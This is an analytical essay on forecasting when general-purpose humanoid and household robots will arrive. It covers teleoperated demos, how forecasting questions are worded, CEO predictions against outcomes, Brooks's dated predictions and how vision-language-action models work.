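*Questions by exmateriae*, a newer series of robot questions that Rivière wrote under a username, lists forecasts from December 2026. Sixteen people gave August 2032 as the date when general-purpose robots will be able to build a small house on their own. That is eight years earlier than the date AI researchers gave in 2023 for robots only wiring a house. It is also the same month that Metaculus users gave in 2025 for a reliable household robot, although building a house seems much harder than doing chores. These two forecasts were made about a year apart by different people, so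 they do not show that anyone holds both views, but they do show that little can be read into a date set by sixteen people.

The same list includes a forecast of how many criteria for wide use in US households robots will meet before 2033. The estimate from 18 forecasters is 3.77 criteria, which depends on how demanding each criterion is and is hard to compare with other forecasts.

### Questions with known outcomes

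A simple way to score a yes-or-no forecast is the squared error, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| China can mass-produce humanoids by the end of 2025 (Metaculus) | 95% in September 2025 | Yes | 0.003 |
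| Tesla puts Optimus on sale by June 30, 2026 (Polymarket) | 4.1% in April 2026 | No | 0.002 |
| 1X delivers a NEO to a home by June 30, 2026 (Manifold) | 9% in April 2026 | No | 0.008 |

These scores are excellent, but the forecasts were easy. All three were made within four months of the deadline, when Chinese factories were already building humanoids and neither Tesla nor 1X planned to sell or deliver one before the deadline. The scores provide no evidence that the same crowds can predict household robots four or five years ahead.

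The Chinese result also depends on what mass production means. Fortune (2026) reported that China had more than 140 humanoid makers and over 330 models in 2025. But Chibo Tang, an investor at the venture capital firm Gobi Partners, told the magazine that companies could not really begin mass production without more demand.

In the Manifold market *Which peak human skills will smart robots have by 2026?*, which closes at the end of 2026, 27 traders gave humanoids a 74% chance of running at 20 km/h but only a 20% chance of highly dexterous work such as stitching or assembling small components. The robot that ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds in Beijing averaged over 40 km/h, twice the required speed. The dexterity condition has no success rate or list of tasks, so its outcome may depend on the creator's judgment of video demonstrations.

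## Remote control, staged demonstrations and the wording of forecasting questions

People who resolve forecasting questions about a robot's abilities often have little evidence besides the maker's own video. Whether the video settles a question depends on the wording, especially on whether the rules allow teleoperation (remote control by a person).

On January 15, 2024, Elon Musk posted a video with the words "Optimus folds a shirt". About 30 minutes later, according to Samaa TV, he added that Tesla's humanoid "cannot yet do this autonomously". A person had operated it remotely (IoT World Today's *Tesla Humanoid Robot Optimus Folds Laundry in New Video*). Viewers had already noticed, because the operator's control glove was partly visible in the video (New Atlas' *Busted*). Tesla had also simplified the task by using a fixed table and a box containing only one shirt, which Musk promised a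 later Optimus would not need.

A question asking whether a humanoid would fold a shirt on video by the end of that month would have resolved yes. If it had required the robot to act autonomously, it would have resolved no, though someone resolving it in the first half hour could easily have got it wrong. If it hadn't mentioned control, its creator would have had to decide whether a remotely controlled robot counted.

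### A party, a home robot and an hour of packages

In October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks, posed for photos and played rock, paper, scissors with guests at a Tesla event near Los Angeles. Tesla did not advertise that people were helping, but this became widely known through Bloomberg's *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024). Citing unnamed sources, Bloomberg reported that employees elsewhere oversaw many of the interactions, although the robots walked without outside control. A voice from at least one robot had disclosed the help, saying "Today, I'm assisted by a human" (Fortune, 2025).

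Even professionals misjudged the evening's demonstration. The investor Gene Munster admitted he had been "fooled", and the analyst Dan Ives concluded that such robots might be much closer than people had thought. Two years later, Musk was still naming hands, durability and AI as problems (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). The demonstration could have resolved a forecasting question about walking as yes and one about serving drinks as no.

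1X was more open about NEO, the home robot it put on sale on October 28, 2025. The launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), listed folding laundry among NEO's chores and offered remote experts for chores it didn't yet know. 1X's product page, *NEO*, claims that the robot "works autonomously by default", but gives "Get the door" as its example of an autonomous task and "Laundry" as its example of a task for the remote expert.

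When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried 1X's robot NEO, a person controlled all of its actions, according to TBPN Digest (2025). NEO's operators wear virtual-reality headsets. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* lists fetching a bottle of water from the fridge as something NEO still had to learn, although the launch statement had promised it would fetch items from the first day. DroneXL (2025) reported that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, spoke frankly with Stern about the operators. But in 2026 the company had still not specified which functions would be fully autonomous at launch, according to OODA Loop.

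1X's later videos need the same caution. In July 2026 it showed NEO's new hands screwing in a light bulb, building with LEGO and picking grapes. Citing an interview in Wired, 钟 (2026) reports in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* that engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them remotely. The video is good evidence of what the hands can do, but Vargas (2026) points out in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO needs reliable autonomy before it can use them for everyday chores.

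Figure's video of a humanoid sorting packages is much better evidence, because it runs for an hour without a cut. The robot turns each package so a scanner can read the label and moves it to another conveyor belt. Epoch AI saw the robot struggle occasionally but recover without long interruptions.

The details come mainly from Figure. Its *Scaling Helix* reports that the company trained the robot on about 60 hours of demonstrations of this job. The robot reportedly averaged 4.05 seconds per package, with about 95% of labels facing the right way. That speed and accuracy may come from different versions of the program. Figure measured 94.4% for a version that took 4.31 seconds, and says only that the faster one stayed "above 92%".

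Figure describes its robot's speed as close to human, while Epoch AI judged the robot to be about four times slower than an average worker. The video did not show whether the robot could handle other types or sizes of package. The demonstration would meet the terms of a forecasting question about an hour of continuous sorting, but not one about replacing a warehouse worker.

### How a true video can mislead

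Most viewers cannot tell from a video who or what is controlling a robot. *Is the Tech Really Ready For a Home Android* (2025), which is about NEO, distinguishes three possibilities: the robot acts autonomously, repeats a fixed sequence of movements, or follows a human operator. The distinction applies to any demonstration. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*, Dipam Patel, a robotics researcher at Purdue University, advises viewers to be very sceptical unless the company explicitly says the robot is completely autonomous.

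Companies can also leave it unclear whether a robot is remotely controlled. In October 2026 Unitree released a promotional video in which its H2-X humanoid fights off an intruder and lifts a car off a trapped person. The video does not show whether someone was controlling the robot, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Unitree claims the robot has about eight hours of endurance, but the caption describes this as standing time.

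Even if nobody steers the robot and every statement is true, a video can give the wrong impression in several ways:

- **Speed:** Companies often play videos at two or four times normal speed. Epoch AI found demonstrations of bedroom tidying accelerated up to ten times.
- **Selected takes:** Physical Intelligence reported an average success rate of about 52% on a set of difficult tasks that included using a key. A robot with that rate has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, so a company can easily film a success.
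- **Familiar objects:** Physical Intelligence's robot turned its key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole. Epoch AI took this as a sign that the company had trained it on those particular locks.
- **Resets:** A person can put everything back in place between attempts, so that the robot never has to deal with the mess left by a failed one. Epoch AI suspects that many industrial demonstrations rely heavily on this.
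- **Help at the hard moment:** Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes by itself, but an employee has to bring it to the container. A video that begins at the container would leave this out.

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Ars Technica that pouring wine from any bottle into any glass in any environment is much harder than doing one backflip on stage. Levine thinks only large-scale, quantitative tests in real places measure what a robot can do.

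### Ten steps at 95%

A robot that performs each step of a chore well can still be bad at the chore. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, needs n steps, and the steps are independent, its chance of finishing is

P = pⁿ

A robot that succeeds 95% of the time at each of ten steps finishes the whole chore with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To finish 95% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time. If a company's advertised "95% success" refers to single steps, its robot may fail at two in five ten-step chores.

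The 60% figure assumes that failures are independent. If they all happen in the same few difficult homes, the robot may finish far more than 60% of chores. Retries help even more. A robot that notices each mistake and gets one more attempt, again with a 95% chance, succeeds at a step 99.75% of the time and at all ten steps about 98% of the time. But a retry can't fix some mistakes, such as a broken glass.

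Figure's robot had a 56% success rate in the company's 30-home test, which gave no partial credit. If each task had ten independent steps, that would correspond to about 94% success per step, so a robot can fail many chores even if it rarely fails at any one step.

### Five points in four existing wordings

The table compares Manifold's question about a household robot before 2030, a Polymarket question about a live video from Figure, Epoch AI's definition of laundry folding, and the laundry question in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

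| | Manifold, household robot | Polymarket, Figure's live video | Epoch AI, laundry | 2023 survey, laundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Robot must navigate and operate autonomously | Assumed in the description | No human control | No rule |
| Attempts | No number | One continuous run | No number | No number |
| Success rate | At most 5% failures per chore | No two-minute gap in the package count | No number, but an average person must find the folding satisfactory | As good and as fast as a median shop employee |
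| Unseen homes | "A variety of residential environments" | Not relevant | Not in the definition, though Epoch AI considers transfer in its rating | No rule |
| Who confirms | Independent reviews, testimonials or case studies, then the question's creator | Figure's video and statements, or credible reporting | Epoch AI's researchers | Nobody |

Manifold's wording is the most complete, but its 5% limit on failures means little without a minimum number of attempts. A robot that fails one time in five has a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row. It would take 59 straight successes to rule out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence. The wording also requires a variety of homes, but doesn't require that the robot has never trained in them.

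Polymarket's question is easy to resolve but measures something narrow. In May 2026 Figure broadcast humanoids sorting small packages, and Polymarket's *How long will Figure's F.03 Robots Run Without Failure?* defined failure as two minutes in which the package counter did not rise. The Rundown Robotics reported that the robots sorted over 140,000 packages in about 110 hours, or about one every 2.8 seconds. They could therefore stop for almost two minutes, long enough to sort about 40 packages at that rate, without failing under Polymarket's definition.

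The counter also did not measure quality. The roboticist Ayanna Howard pointed out that the robots placed some packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and knocked one off the belt, according to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. These would count as errors in a warehouse, but not under the terms of the forecasting question.

Some viewers suspected hidden teleoperation when the robots paused or touched their heads. Polymarket describes the robots as "fully autonomous" in its rules but does not specify how the question should resolve if they were not. A yes-or-no version of the question again relied heavily on Figure, since an interruption in the video counted as a failure only if Figure said a failure had occurred. That rule is convenient if Figure is honest, but the company has an obvious interest in the answer.

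### NEO under two of the rules

On October 25, 2026, shortly before 1X's planned first home deliveries, the Russian magazine Компьютерра (2026) still described NEO as a robot controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

NEO would probably not count under Manifold's household question, though the question's wording is less clear than it looks. The robot must move and operate in a home "autonomously", but the list of chores doesn't repeat that word. Someone could argue that laundry folded by remote control counts as a success, because an operator session booked in advance isn't an error that a person has to fix. One trader rejected this kind of reading, saying that a teleoperated robot is "hardly autonomous", and the question's creator would very likely agree. NEO also lacks the required evidence that it can reliably do five complete chores in real homes.

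The Forecasting Research Institute's slow scenario for 2030 allows its dishwasher-loading robots occasional human guidance. NEO would fit that part of the scenario if an operator took over only for one wedged glass, but not if the operator steered it throughout. The video would look the same in both cases, so a panel judging NEO would need 1X's records of who was in control and for how long.

### A laundry question with fewer gaps

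A better question could ask: will a robot fold ordinary household laundry without human help before January 1, 2030? The answer would be yes if one model of robot, running the same software throughout, passed a test under these rules before that date:

- An organization with no financial interest in the robot runs the test, announces it in advance and publishes every attempt.
- The organization chooses ten homes. The robot has not trained in these homes or with the clothes in them.
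- The robot folds ten loads in each home. A load is 20 items as they come out of the household's dryer, including T-shirts, trousers, sweaters and towels, with some items inside out.
- A load succeeds if the robot folds and stacks at least 18 of the 20 items within two hours, to a standard that a member of the household accepts, and damages nothing.
- Nobody steers the robot, gives it hints, or touches the robot or the clothes during a load. Any such help makes the load a failure.
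- At least 90 of the 100 loads succeed.

Allowing two bad items per load makes each load much easier to pass. A robot that folds each item correctly 95% of the time, the rate Physical Intelligence reported for T-shirts and shorts, would fold all 20 correctly in only 36% of loads but at least 18 in 92%. Testing multiple loads makes a lucky pass less likely. If loads are independent, a robot that succeeds at 80% of them has less than a 1% chance of passing, while one that succeeds at 95% has about a 99% chance.

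The wording still has loopholes. If nobody pays for the test, the answer is no even if capable robots exist. A company could practise in hundreds of similar homes and agree to a public test only once it expected to pass, which is acceptable for a question about ability but makes the date of success later. There is no price limit, so a machine that no household could afford would count. The household might also accept badly folded sweaters out of politeness.

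Hidden remote control is the hardest loophole to close. The tester could disconnect the robot from the internet, but that would also exclude robots whose programs run on a distant computer. Otherwise, the tester has to inspect the maker's control records and trust that they are complete.

### Robots that need occasional help

Strict rules of this kind can also exclude robots that people would gladly use. Amazon's Vulcan does commercial work, though it sometimes has to call a person. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for over six months, with people operating them remotely in many unusual situations. The Robot Report suggests that 1X should offer NEO mainly as a robot for remote workers to control, who could use it to clean homes and hotels or help in elder care.

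How useful such a robot is depends largely on how much human time it needs. The robot with ten steps at 95% makes an average of half a mistake per chore. If an operator can fix each mistake in two minutes, the average chore takes one minute of human work, and one operator could look after many robots. The same robot finishes only 60% of chores alone, so it would fail most strict tests. An operator who steers a robot through an entire wash saves the owner's time but still has to do the work. 1X employs its operators in the United States, so that work is expensive. The operator may also see into the home through the robot's cameras, a privacy concern that the Wall Street Journal raised in a passage quoted in eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help*.

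This is a good reason to ask a second question, but not to drop the autonomy rule from the first, because Tesla's remotely controlled robot could already fold a shirt in 2024. State of AI, reviewing its mistaken forecast about humanoids, lists the frequency of human intervention as one kind of evidence worth watching. A question about useful laundry robots could therefore be when a company will publish audited records from 100 paying households showing an average of less than five minutes of human help per load, including remote help.

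## What heads of robot companies have promised, and what came of it

Heads of robot companies also predict when their robots will reach milestones, usually on stage, in interviews or on calls with investors. They know their own machines better than any survey respondent does, but they also gain more from predicting an early date. They may promise a prototype, a number of robots built, a sale or a chore completed by a robot, and each kind of promise needs to be scored separately.

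### Elon Musk on Optimus

Musk announced Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, in August 2021, with a performer in a robot costume on stage, and expected a prototype the following year. Tesla showed one in September 2022. That year Musk also said people could probably buy an Optimus "within three to five years", as O'Brien recalled in *The question is really just how long it will take* (2025).

Musk's later promises were more specific, and they turned out worse.

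| Made | Promise | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype | 2022 | Met |
| 2022 | People can probably buy an Optimus | 2025 to 2027 | Not on sale, but a year of the range remains |
| April 2024 | Optimus does useful work in Tesla's factories | End of 2024 | Missed, apart from trials |
| April 2024 | Tesla may be able to sell Optimus to outside customers | End of 2025 | Missed; Musk now says around the end of 2027 |
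| January 2025 | Tesla builds several thousand robots | End of 2025 | Very probably missed, by about a year |
| October 2026 | A video of Optimus doing tasks nobody has programmed in advance | About December 21, 2026 | Not yet due |

*Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) summarizes a report in The Information that Tesla built a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 and several hundred a week in August. Even a full year at three dozen a week would give only about 1,900 robots, so Tesla is unlikely to have built several thousand in 2025. If it has built at least 300 a week since August, its total passed several thousand in the autumn of 2026.

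The robots Tesla has built are not yet useful. Tesla uses most of them for testing, training and data collection. Those in its factories work in supervised areas on specific tasks that engineers have programmed. Tesla described the robots as its first of production quality (胡, 2026, *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*), but The Information reported that the version Tesla plans to sell still has to pass stricter durability tests.

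Musk's delays therefore depend on what he promised. The prototype was on time, production was about a year late, and outside sales are running two years late. These are too few cases for a reliable average, but a delay of one to two years is a fair summary for anything beyond a prototype.

Another way to measure the delay is to compare how far a date has moved with how much time has passed. Between April 2024 and December 2026, about 32 months, the date for outside sales moved by 24 months. It slipped by r = 24/32 = 0.75 months for every month that went by. If that continues, and d months remain until the current date, the real wait is

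T = d / (1 − r)

With 13 months left until the end of 2027, T is 13/0.25, or 52 months, which gives April 2031. This is a crude extrapolation from a single series, and there is some reason to expect an earlier date. In January 2026 Musk had already named late 2027 for public sales, so that date has held for most of a year. In October 2025 the median Metaculus forecast for when US consumers could get a Tesla robot was May 2029, between Musk's date and the extrapolation.

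Musk has also admitted more uncertainty recently. According to Lambert, Musk said on the October 2026 earnings call that Tesla still had to make sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. Its fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects but also survive constant wear, and unlike human skin, they cannot heal. Musk expected production to take at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week.

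It is less clear when households would get one. At Tesla's shareholder meeting on December 3, Musk said Optimus could reach homes in roughly a year, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) describes a slower rollout, with dangerous and repetitive industrial work first and homes later, as output grows. Tesla has not announced a price or opened orders. If it sells a robot to an ordinary buyer before the end of 2027, Musk's loose forecast from 2022 will have been right, though his more precise ones from 2024 and 2025 were wrong.

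### Homes in 2025, factories by 2030 and every physical task

Brett Adcock, who runs Figure, said in February 2025 that the company would start early tests of its humanoids in homes that year. Figure's 30-home test in 2026 had no customers, so it is still some way from a household living with the robot. Adcock had also described a path to 100,000 robots within four years, or by early 2029.

In March 2025 Bernt Børnich of 1X planned to have the NEO robot in a few hundred to a few thousand homes by the end of the year, as an early test. In October 2025 1X instead opened preorders, with deliveries to start in 2026, and a year later deliveries had not begun. 1X may have tried robots in some homes in the meantime, but probably not in hundreds. If so, the promise was at least ten months late by late October 2026. The robots about to be delivered would still rely on remote operators for some chores.

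Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips and software to robot makers, said in March 2025 that humanoids would be widely used in factories in less than five years, or before March 2030. He did not define wide use. If companies ship 1.2 million humanoids in 2030, as Bank of America forecasts, people will disagree about whether that counts, since the number is small compared with the hundreds of millions of people who work in factories.

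In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* and its accompanying posts, Brooks mentions the head of a humanoid company who expects the robots to be in 10% of US households by 2030. With roughly 130 million households in the United States, that would take about 13 million robots. This is more than five times the 2.4 million or so humanoids that Bank of America's figures imply worldwide by then, for factories and homes together.

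David Reger, the head of the German company Neura Robotics, made the boldest prediction. In August 2026 he claimed that robots would take over every physical task in the next two to five years, with "no exceptions", according to Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task*. His claim will be wrong if even one physical task still needs a person after August 2031. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 did not expect machines to be able to replace surgeons until after 2053.

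Other company leaders are much more cautious, so quoting only Musk and Reger gives a misleading picture of what the industry expects. At a humanoid robotics conference in December 2025, Cosima du Pasquier, whose start-up Haptica Robotics works on robot touch, told O'Brien that the field had "a very, very big hill to climb". In a Wall Street Journal article quoted by Brooks, Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave said that humanoids, like Apple's failed Newton handheld computer, were the right idea but ahead of the technology.

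### Levine's five years

Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence has given the best-explained estimate. In September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* when a robot could run a house as well as a human housekeeper.

Levine's median estimate was five years, or 2030, for a robot that could follow one standing instruction from its owner for six months or a year. The instruction might be to make dinner at six, do laundry on Saturdays and ask about the shopping every Monday. Levine was reluctant to name a date, because robots will probably take on more work gradually, as programming assistants have, but gave that figure after Patel asked whether the median was under ten years and then whether it was over five.

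The estimate depends on what Levine calls a flywheel. A company first releases a robot that does one narrow job people want done. The robot's experience improves its software so that it can do more jobs, and more robots then collect more experience. On this view the important date is when the process starts, which Levine hoped would be within one or two years.

Patel objected that Google began its driverless car project in 2009 and that the cars took well over ten years to become a real service. A household robot might likewise give a good demonstration in 2030 and need another decade of work. Levine gave several reasons to expect faster progress:

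- Software for recognizing what is in a scene is far better than it was in 2009, so a good demonstration is more likely to carry over to new places.
- Models trained on language and images can make sensible guesses about situations a robot has never met, such as what a "slippery floor" sign implies.
- A robot that folds a shirt badly can see the mistake, try again and learn from it. A car often can't undo its mistakes.
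- People working beside a robot can teach it in words. While developing π0.5, Physical Intelligence found that once the model was good enough, telling it the next step helped it improve.

Levine did not claim that handling objects is easier than driving, and called it much harder in some ways.

There is already some evidence for the flywheel. When Weave added data from its own robots to the training of Physical Intelligence's models, interventions per load of laundry fell by half. But a household robot needs many such improvements. Going from one intervention per load to one per hundred loads takes almost seven halvings (2⁷ = 128), and each may need much more data than the one before. Levine did not estimate how fast errors would fall, although the forecast depends most on that rate.

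Levine also said that an estimate under ten years was reasonable if the researchers were "a bit lucky" and things went to plan. A median forecast has to account for the chance that things don't go to plan. Suppose research has a 60% chance of going to plan, and a household robot has a 60% chance of arriving within five years if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 40%, so the median would be after 2030.

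Levine's hope for a useful robot within one or two years has held up better. By early 2026 DYNA's robots were folding towels for paying clients, although DYNA is not Levine's company and towels are about the easiest laundry to fold. This was a much smaller promise than Musk's, which is probably why it came true. Levine's 2030 date for a household robot is still earlier than the Metaculus median of August 2032, even though his version would have to work for months with little supervision.

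### Brooks's dates since 2018

Rodney Brooks, the best-known sceptic, founded both iRobot, which made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and Rethink Robotics, which sold thousands of robots with human-like upper bodies to factories before it closed in 2018. On January 1, 2018, he published a list of dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year.

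| Event | Brooks's date, set in 2018 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A robot carries a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door, in a laboratory demonstration | No earlier than 2025 | Correct |
| Companies deploy such delivery robots | No earlier than 2028 | Scored early as correct |
| A robot helps older people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | No earlier than 2028 | Scored early as correct |
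| A robot gets around almost any US home, in a laboratory demonstration | No earlier than 2026 | Correct |
| The same robot as an expensive product | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
| The same robot as an affordable product | No earlier than 2035 | Open |
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | No earlier than 2030, and "I hope" by 2040 | Open |

In July 2026 Brooks scored the two 2028 predictions eighteen months early because, he said, nobody had yet shown a robot that could reliably do even one of the care tasks, or shown a plausible delivery to the door. This is reasonable, since a company would have to go from no convincing demonstration to deployment in that time.

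"No earlier than" predictions are much easier to get right than median dates. On the probability curve F(t), "no earlier than 2028" means that F is close to zero at the end of 2027, but it does not specify when F reaches 50%. Predicting "no earlier than 2100" for every robot on the list would have produced an equally good record so far. Predictions that also give a latest date are a harder test, but there are few of them. Brooks expected frequent suborbital tourist flights by 2026, which did not happen. This supports his own verdict that the predictions were, if anything, slightly too optimistic.

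Brooks also judges his own forecasts. One was that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose their own pick-up and drop-off points in a major US city before 2032. On an ordinary reading, Waymo already offers this. Brooks replies that the cars are not what companies had promised, because remote staff sometimes direct them and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open. Since 2025 he has used a separate label, "hemming and hawing", for such cases. His point about hidden human help is fair and applies equally to NEO, but an outside judge might well have marked the prediction as too pessimistic.

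In 2025 Brooks added a prediction that the dexterity of robots in real use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. "Pathetic" has no agreed measure, and Brooks allows that dexterity could improve markedly and still deserve the word. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, from September 2025, he makes a more testable claim, that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. That means after September 2035, nearly eight years later than Musk's date for a useful Optimus at scale, so at least one of the two forecasts will be badly wrong.

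The first evidence against the claim may come from simpler machines. Agility Robotics announced in late 2025 that its two-legged robot Digit would carry tubs in a Texas warehouse for the retailer Mercado Libre. If Digit makes money there, Brooks could defend the claim only by arguing that lifting a tub takes less than minimal dexterity.

Brooks has a stronger case on the speed of production. SpaceX increased launches of its Falcon 9 rocket by 38% a year for eight years, which Brooks considers very fast for a complex technology. At that rate, Tesla would need about twelve years to go from 400 robots a week to 20,000. The comparison is too pessimistic for the early stages, since Tesla raised its output about tenfold within months in 2026. But to meet Musk's timeline of "at least a year", Tesla would need another fiftyfold increase while its engineers are still changing the robot's hands.

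### Can robots learn dexterity from video?

Brooks begins his argument about dexterity with how computers learned to recognize speech, label images and write text from huge amounts of data. He says that in each case people had first put the data into a suitable form, although many engineers concluded that they should feed in the data and let the network work out the rest. Speech systems split sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods from telephone engineering. Image networks are structured to recognize a cat equally well anywhere in a picture. Language models break text into common fragments before they learn anything else.

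People have long been able to record and replay sound and images, but not what a hand feels. Figure and Tesla have said they train humanoids largely on video of people doing tasks, and Tesla's workers have worn helmets and backpacks with five cameras to record it. Video shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or whether an object is starting to slip.

To show how much this matters, Brooks points to an experiment in Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches and took about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, about 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger.

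Brooks's second objection is to what the robots learn. A typical robot policy maps current sensor readings directly to the robot's next action. People often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, so a robot may need to learn the plan as well. Brooks is confident that companies are collecting the wrong data and having robots learn the wrong thing, but he is less sure of his suggestion that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

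The match experiment supports Brooks less than it first appears to, because the woman still lit the match with numb fingertips. Robots get at least as much time as she took in some useful tests. Epoch AI, for example, lets them take four times as long as a person for furniture and ten times as long for laundry. But the woman could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her fingers, and she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips, both of which a robot trained only on video lacks.

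Better evidence against Brooks's view comes from robots with wrist cameras, which give a close view of the point of contact. When a gripper squeezes a sleeve, the camera shows the cloth bunching, so vision can partly replace touch. The roboticist Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, had proposed a list of difficult tasks for humanoids, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out. Physical Intelligence took its sock and key tests from this list. Its robots had simple two-fingered grippers and no touch sensors, and they succeeded about 52% of the time on the difficult tasks.

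That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that such tasks are impossible without touch, but a robot that fails half the time is far from dexterous. The company also trained its robots on each task. Physical Intelligence and Brooks agree that data is the problem, but disagree about whether the data needs to include touch. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Physical Intelligence explains that it has to create its own datasets because the internet contains no record of robots' actions.

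Tesla has moved away from relying on video alone. Its engineers now plan to start with human data and then have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise in simulation and in the real world, in what Tesla calls the Optimus Academy. Robots can learn from practice which grips fail, even if they can't feel why. Researchers at MIT are trying to collect the touch data that Brooks thinks is missing. A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres away, and moves both together while sensors in the robot's fingers record touch.

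How much touch matters depends on the task. Holson points out that folding towels and T-shirts needs little force and accuracy of only one to three centimetres. Brooks's argument is therefore a weak reason to doubt early dates for laundry, but a much stronger one for tasks where the hand hides the object or the result depends on force, such as fastening buttons, wiring a house or lifting an older person out of bed.

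### What each side gains

Tesla's share price gives Musk a reason to be optimistic. In early December 2026 the company was worth about $1.68 trillion, according to 每经网's *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (2026). Its net profit for the third quarter was $787 million, as 胡 reported. At that rate investors were paying more than 500 times a year's profit, which makes sense only if they expect new products to earn far more than its cars do. Musk told shareholders that Optimus, which currently brings in no revenue, could eventually bring in about 80% of Tesla's total. Operating income fell 56% as spending on AI and Optimus rose, according to Lambert's *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (2026), so Tesla also needs shareholders to be patient.

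Musk's pay gives him a reason to build robots and also a reason to announce optimistic dates for them. For 2025, Tesla disclosed a total of about $158 billion, nearly all of it in shares that he earns only by meeting long-term goals. One goal is to deliver a million robots. Others concern Tesla's market value, which an exciting date can raise long before the company delivers any robots.

Start-ups such as Figure, 1X and Neura have to raise money before they can sell many robots, and investors may prefer the company that promises the earliest date. Nvidia earns money when robot makers buy its chips, whether or not their robots work. Levine has a similar interest as a founder, although in the interview he gave no product date to attract buyers.

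Brooks also has a commercial interest. His latest company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he writes that investors have asked why anyone would build them when humanoids will take over most jobs within two years. Doubt about humanoids therefore helps Robust.AI compete for investment. The company's website promotes Fernholz's *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, a New York Times feature about Brooks's criticism. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Brooks calls the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking", a phrase that also attracts attention.

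Brooks publishes detailed reasons for disbelieving humanoid companies, which lets others find mistakes, and some now need correcting. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that their robots had not demonstrated any practical work, but Figure's humanoids had already sorted packages for an hour on video. In May they did so for about 110 hours. In July Brooks complained that the homes in humanoid videos were film sets. Two months later, Figure ran a test in 30 real homes. Both results are more than staged performances, but neither shows a robot ready for a family's home.

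People with an interest in the outcome can still give an accurate date, so it helps to distinguish forecasts from targets and sales messages. Levine's five years is a forecast, since he gave a median and reasons. Tesla's managers reportedly have a target of more than 1,000 robots a week by the end of 2026, which they can miss without having misjudged the technology. Reger's "no exceptions" reads as a sales message, because it leaves no room for doubt about any task. Musk's dates are harder to classify. The October 2026 date comes with a list of unsolved problems, as a forecast should, but Musk gave no probability that Tesla would solve them in time.

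## How forecasts changed after general-purpose robot models appeared

Many of the best-known robot forecasts are older than the models that now control the most advanced experimental robots. Katja Grace's team last surveyed AI researchers in October 2023, about three months after Google DeepMind presented RT-2, one of the first vision-language-action models (VLAs). If VLAs make it easier to teach robots physical tasks, people who made forecasts before VLAs appeared should have since moved their dates earlier. Few people have published dates both before and after, and some of them moved their dates earlier while others moved them later.

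### From image and instruction to movement

Older robot software was usually a chain of separate programs. One found the object in the camera image, another planned a path for the arm, and engineers had to design and tune each separately, as rayansmalik explains in *Startups to Join*. A VLA replaces the chain with one neural network, which usually receives the positions of the robot's joints as well as the images and the instruction, and outputs movements. The robot carries them out, and the cycle repeats with new images.

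RT-2 uses a model built for language to control a robot arm. Google DeepMind divided the range of each movement into 256 numbered steps, so the model could output the next movement as a short string of numbers for distance, rotation and gripper opening. If the sideways range were 20 centimetres, each step would be about 0.8 millimetres. Later models such as Physical Intelligence's π0 output smooth movements instead of numbered steps.

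The training examples come mostly from people who teleoperate the robot. In the simplest version, training adjusts the network to minimize

L = (1/N) Σ |π(oᵢ, cᵢ) − aᵢ|²

Here oᵢ is what the robot senses at moment i, cᵢ is the instruction, aᵢ is the movement the person made, and π(oᵢ, cᵢ) is the movement the network outputs. L is the average squared difference between the two movements over N recorded moments.

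An engineer can use this method to teach an untrained network a single skill, but the network has to learn everything from examples of that skill, including what a sleeve looks like. A VLA's developers start with a model already trained on text and images, so it can recognize a teapot and connect it with water before it controls a robot. They then train it on many robots and tasks. The data for π0 included clearing dishes, packing, folding and assembly on several types of robot, according to the machine-learning company Weights & Biases. Developers add examples of the particular job last.

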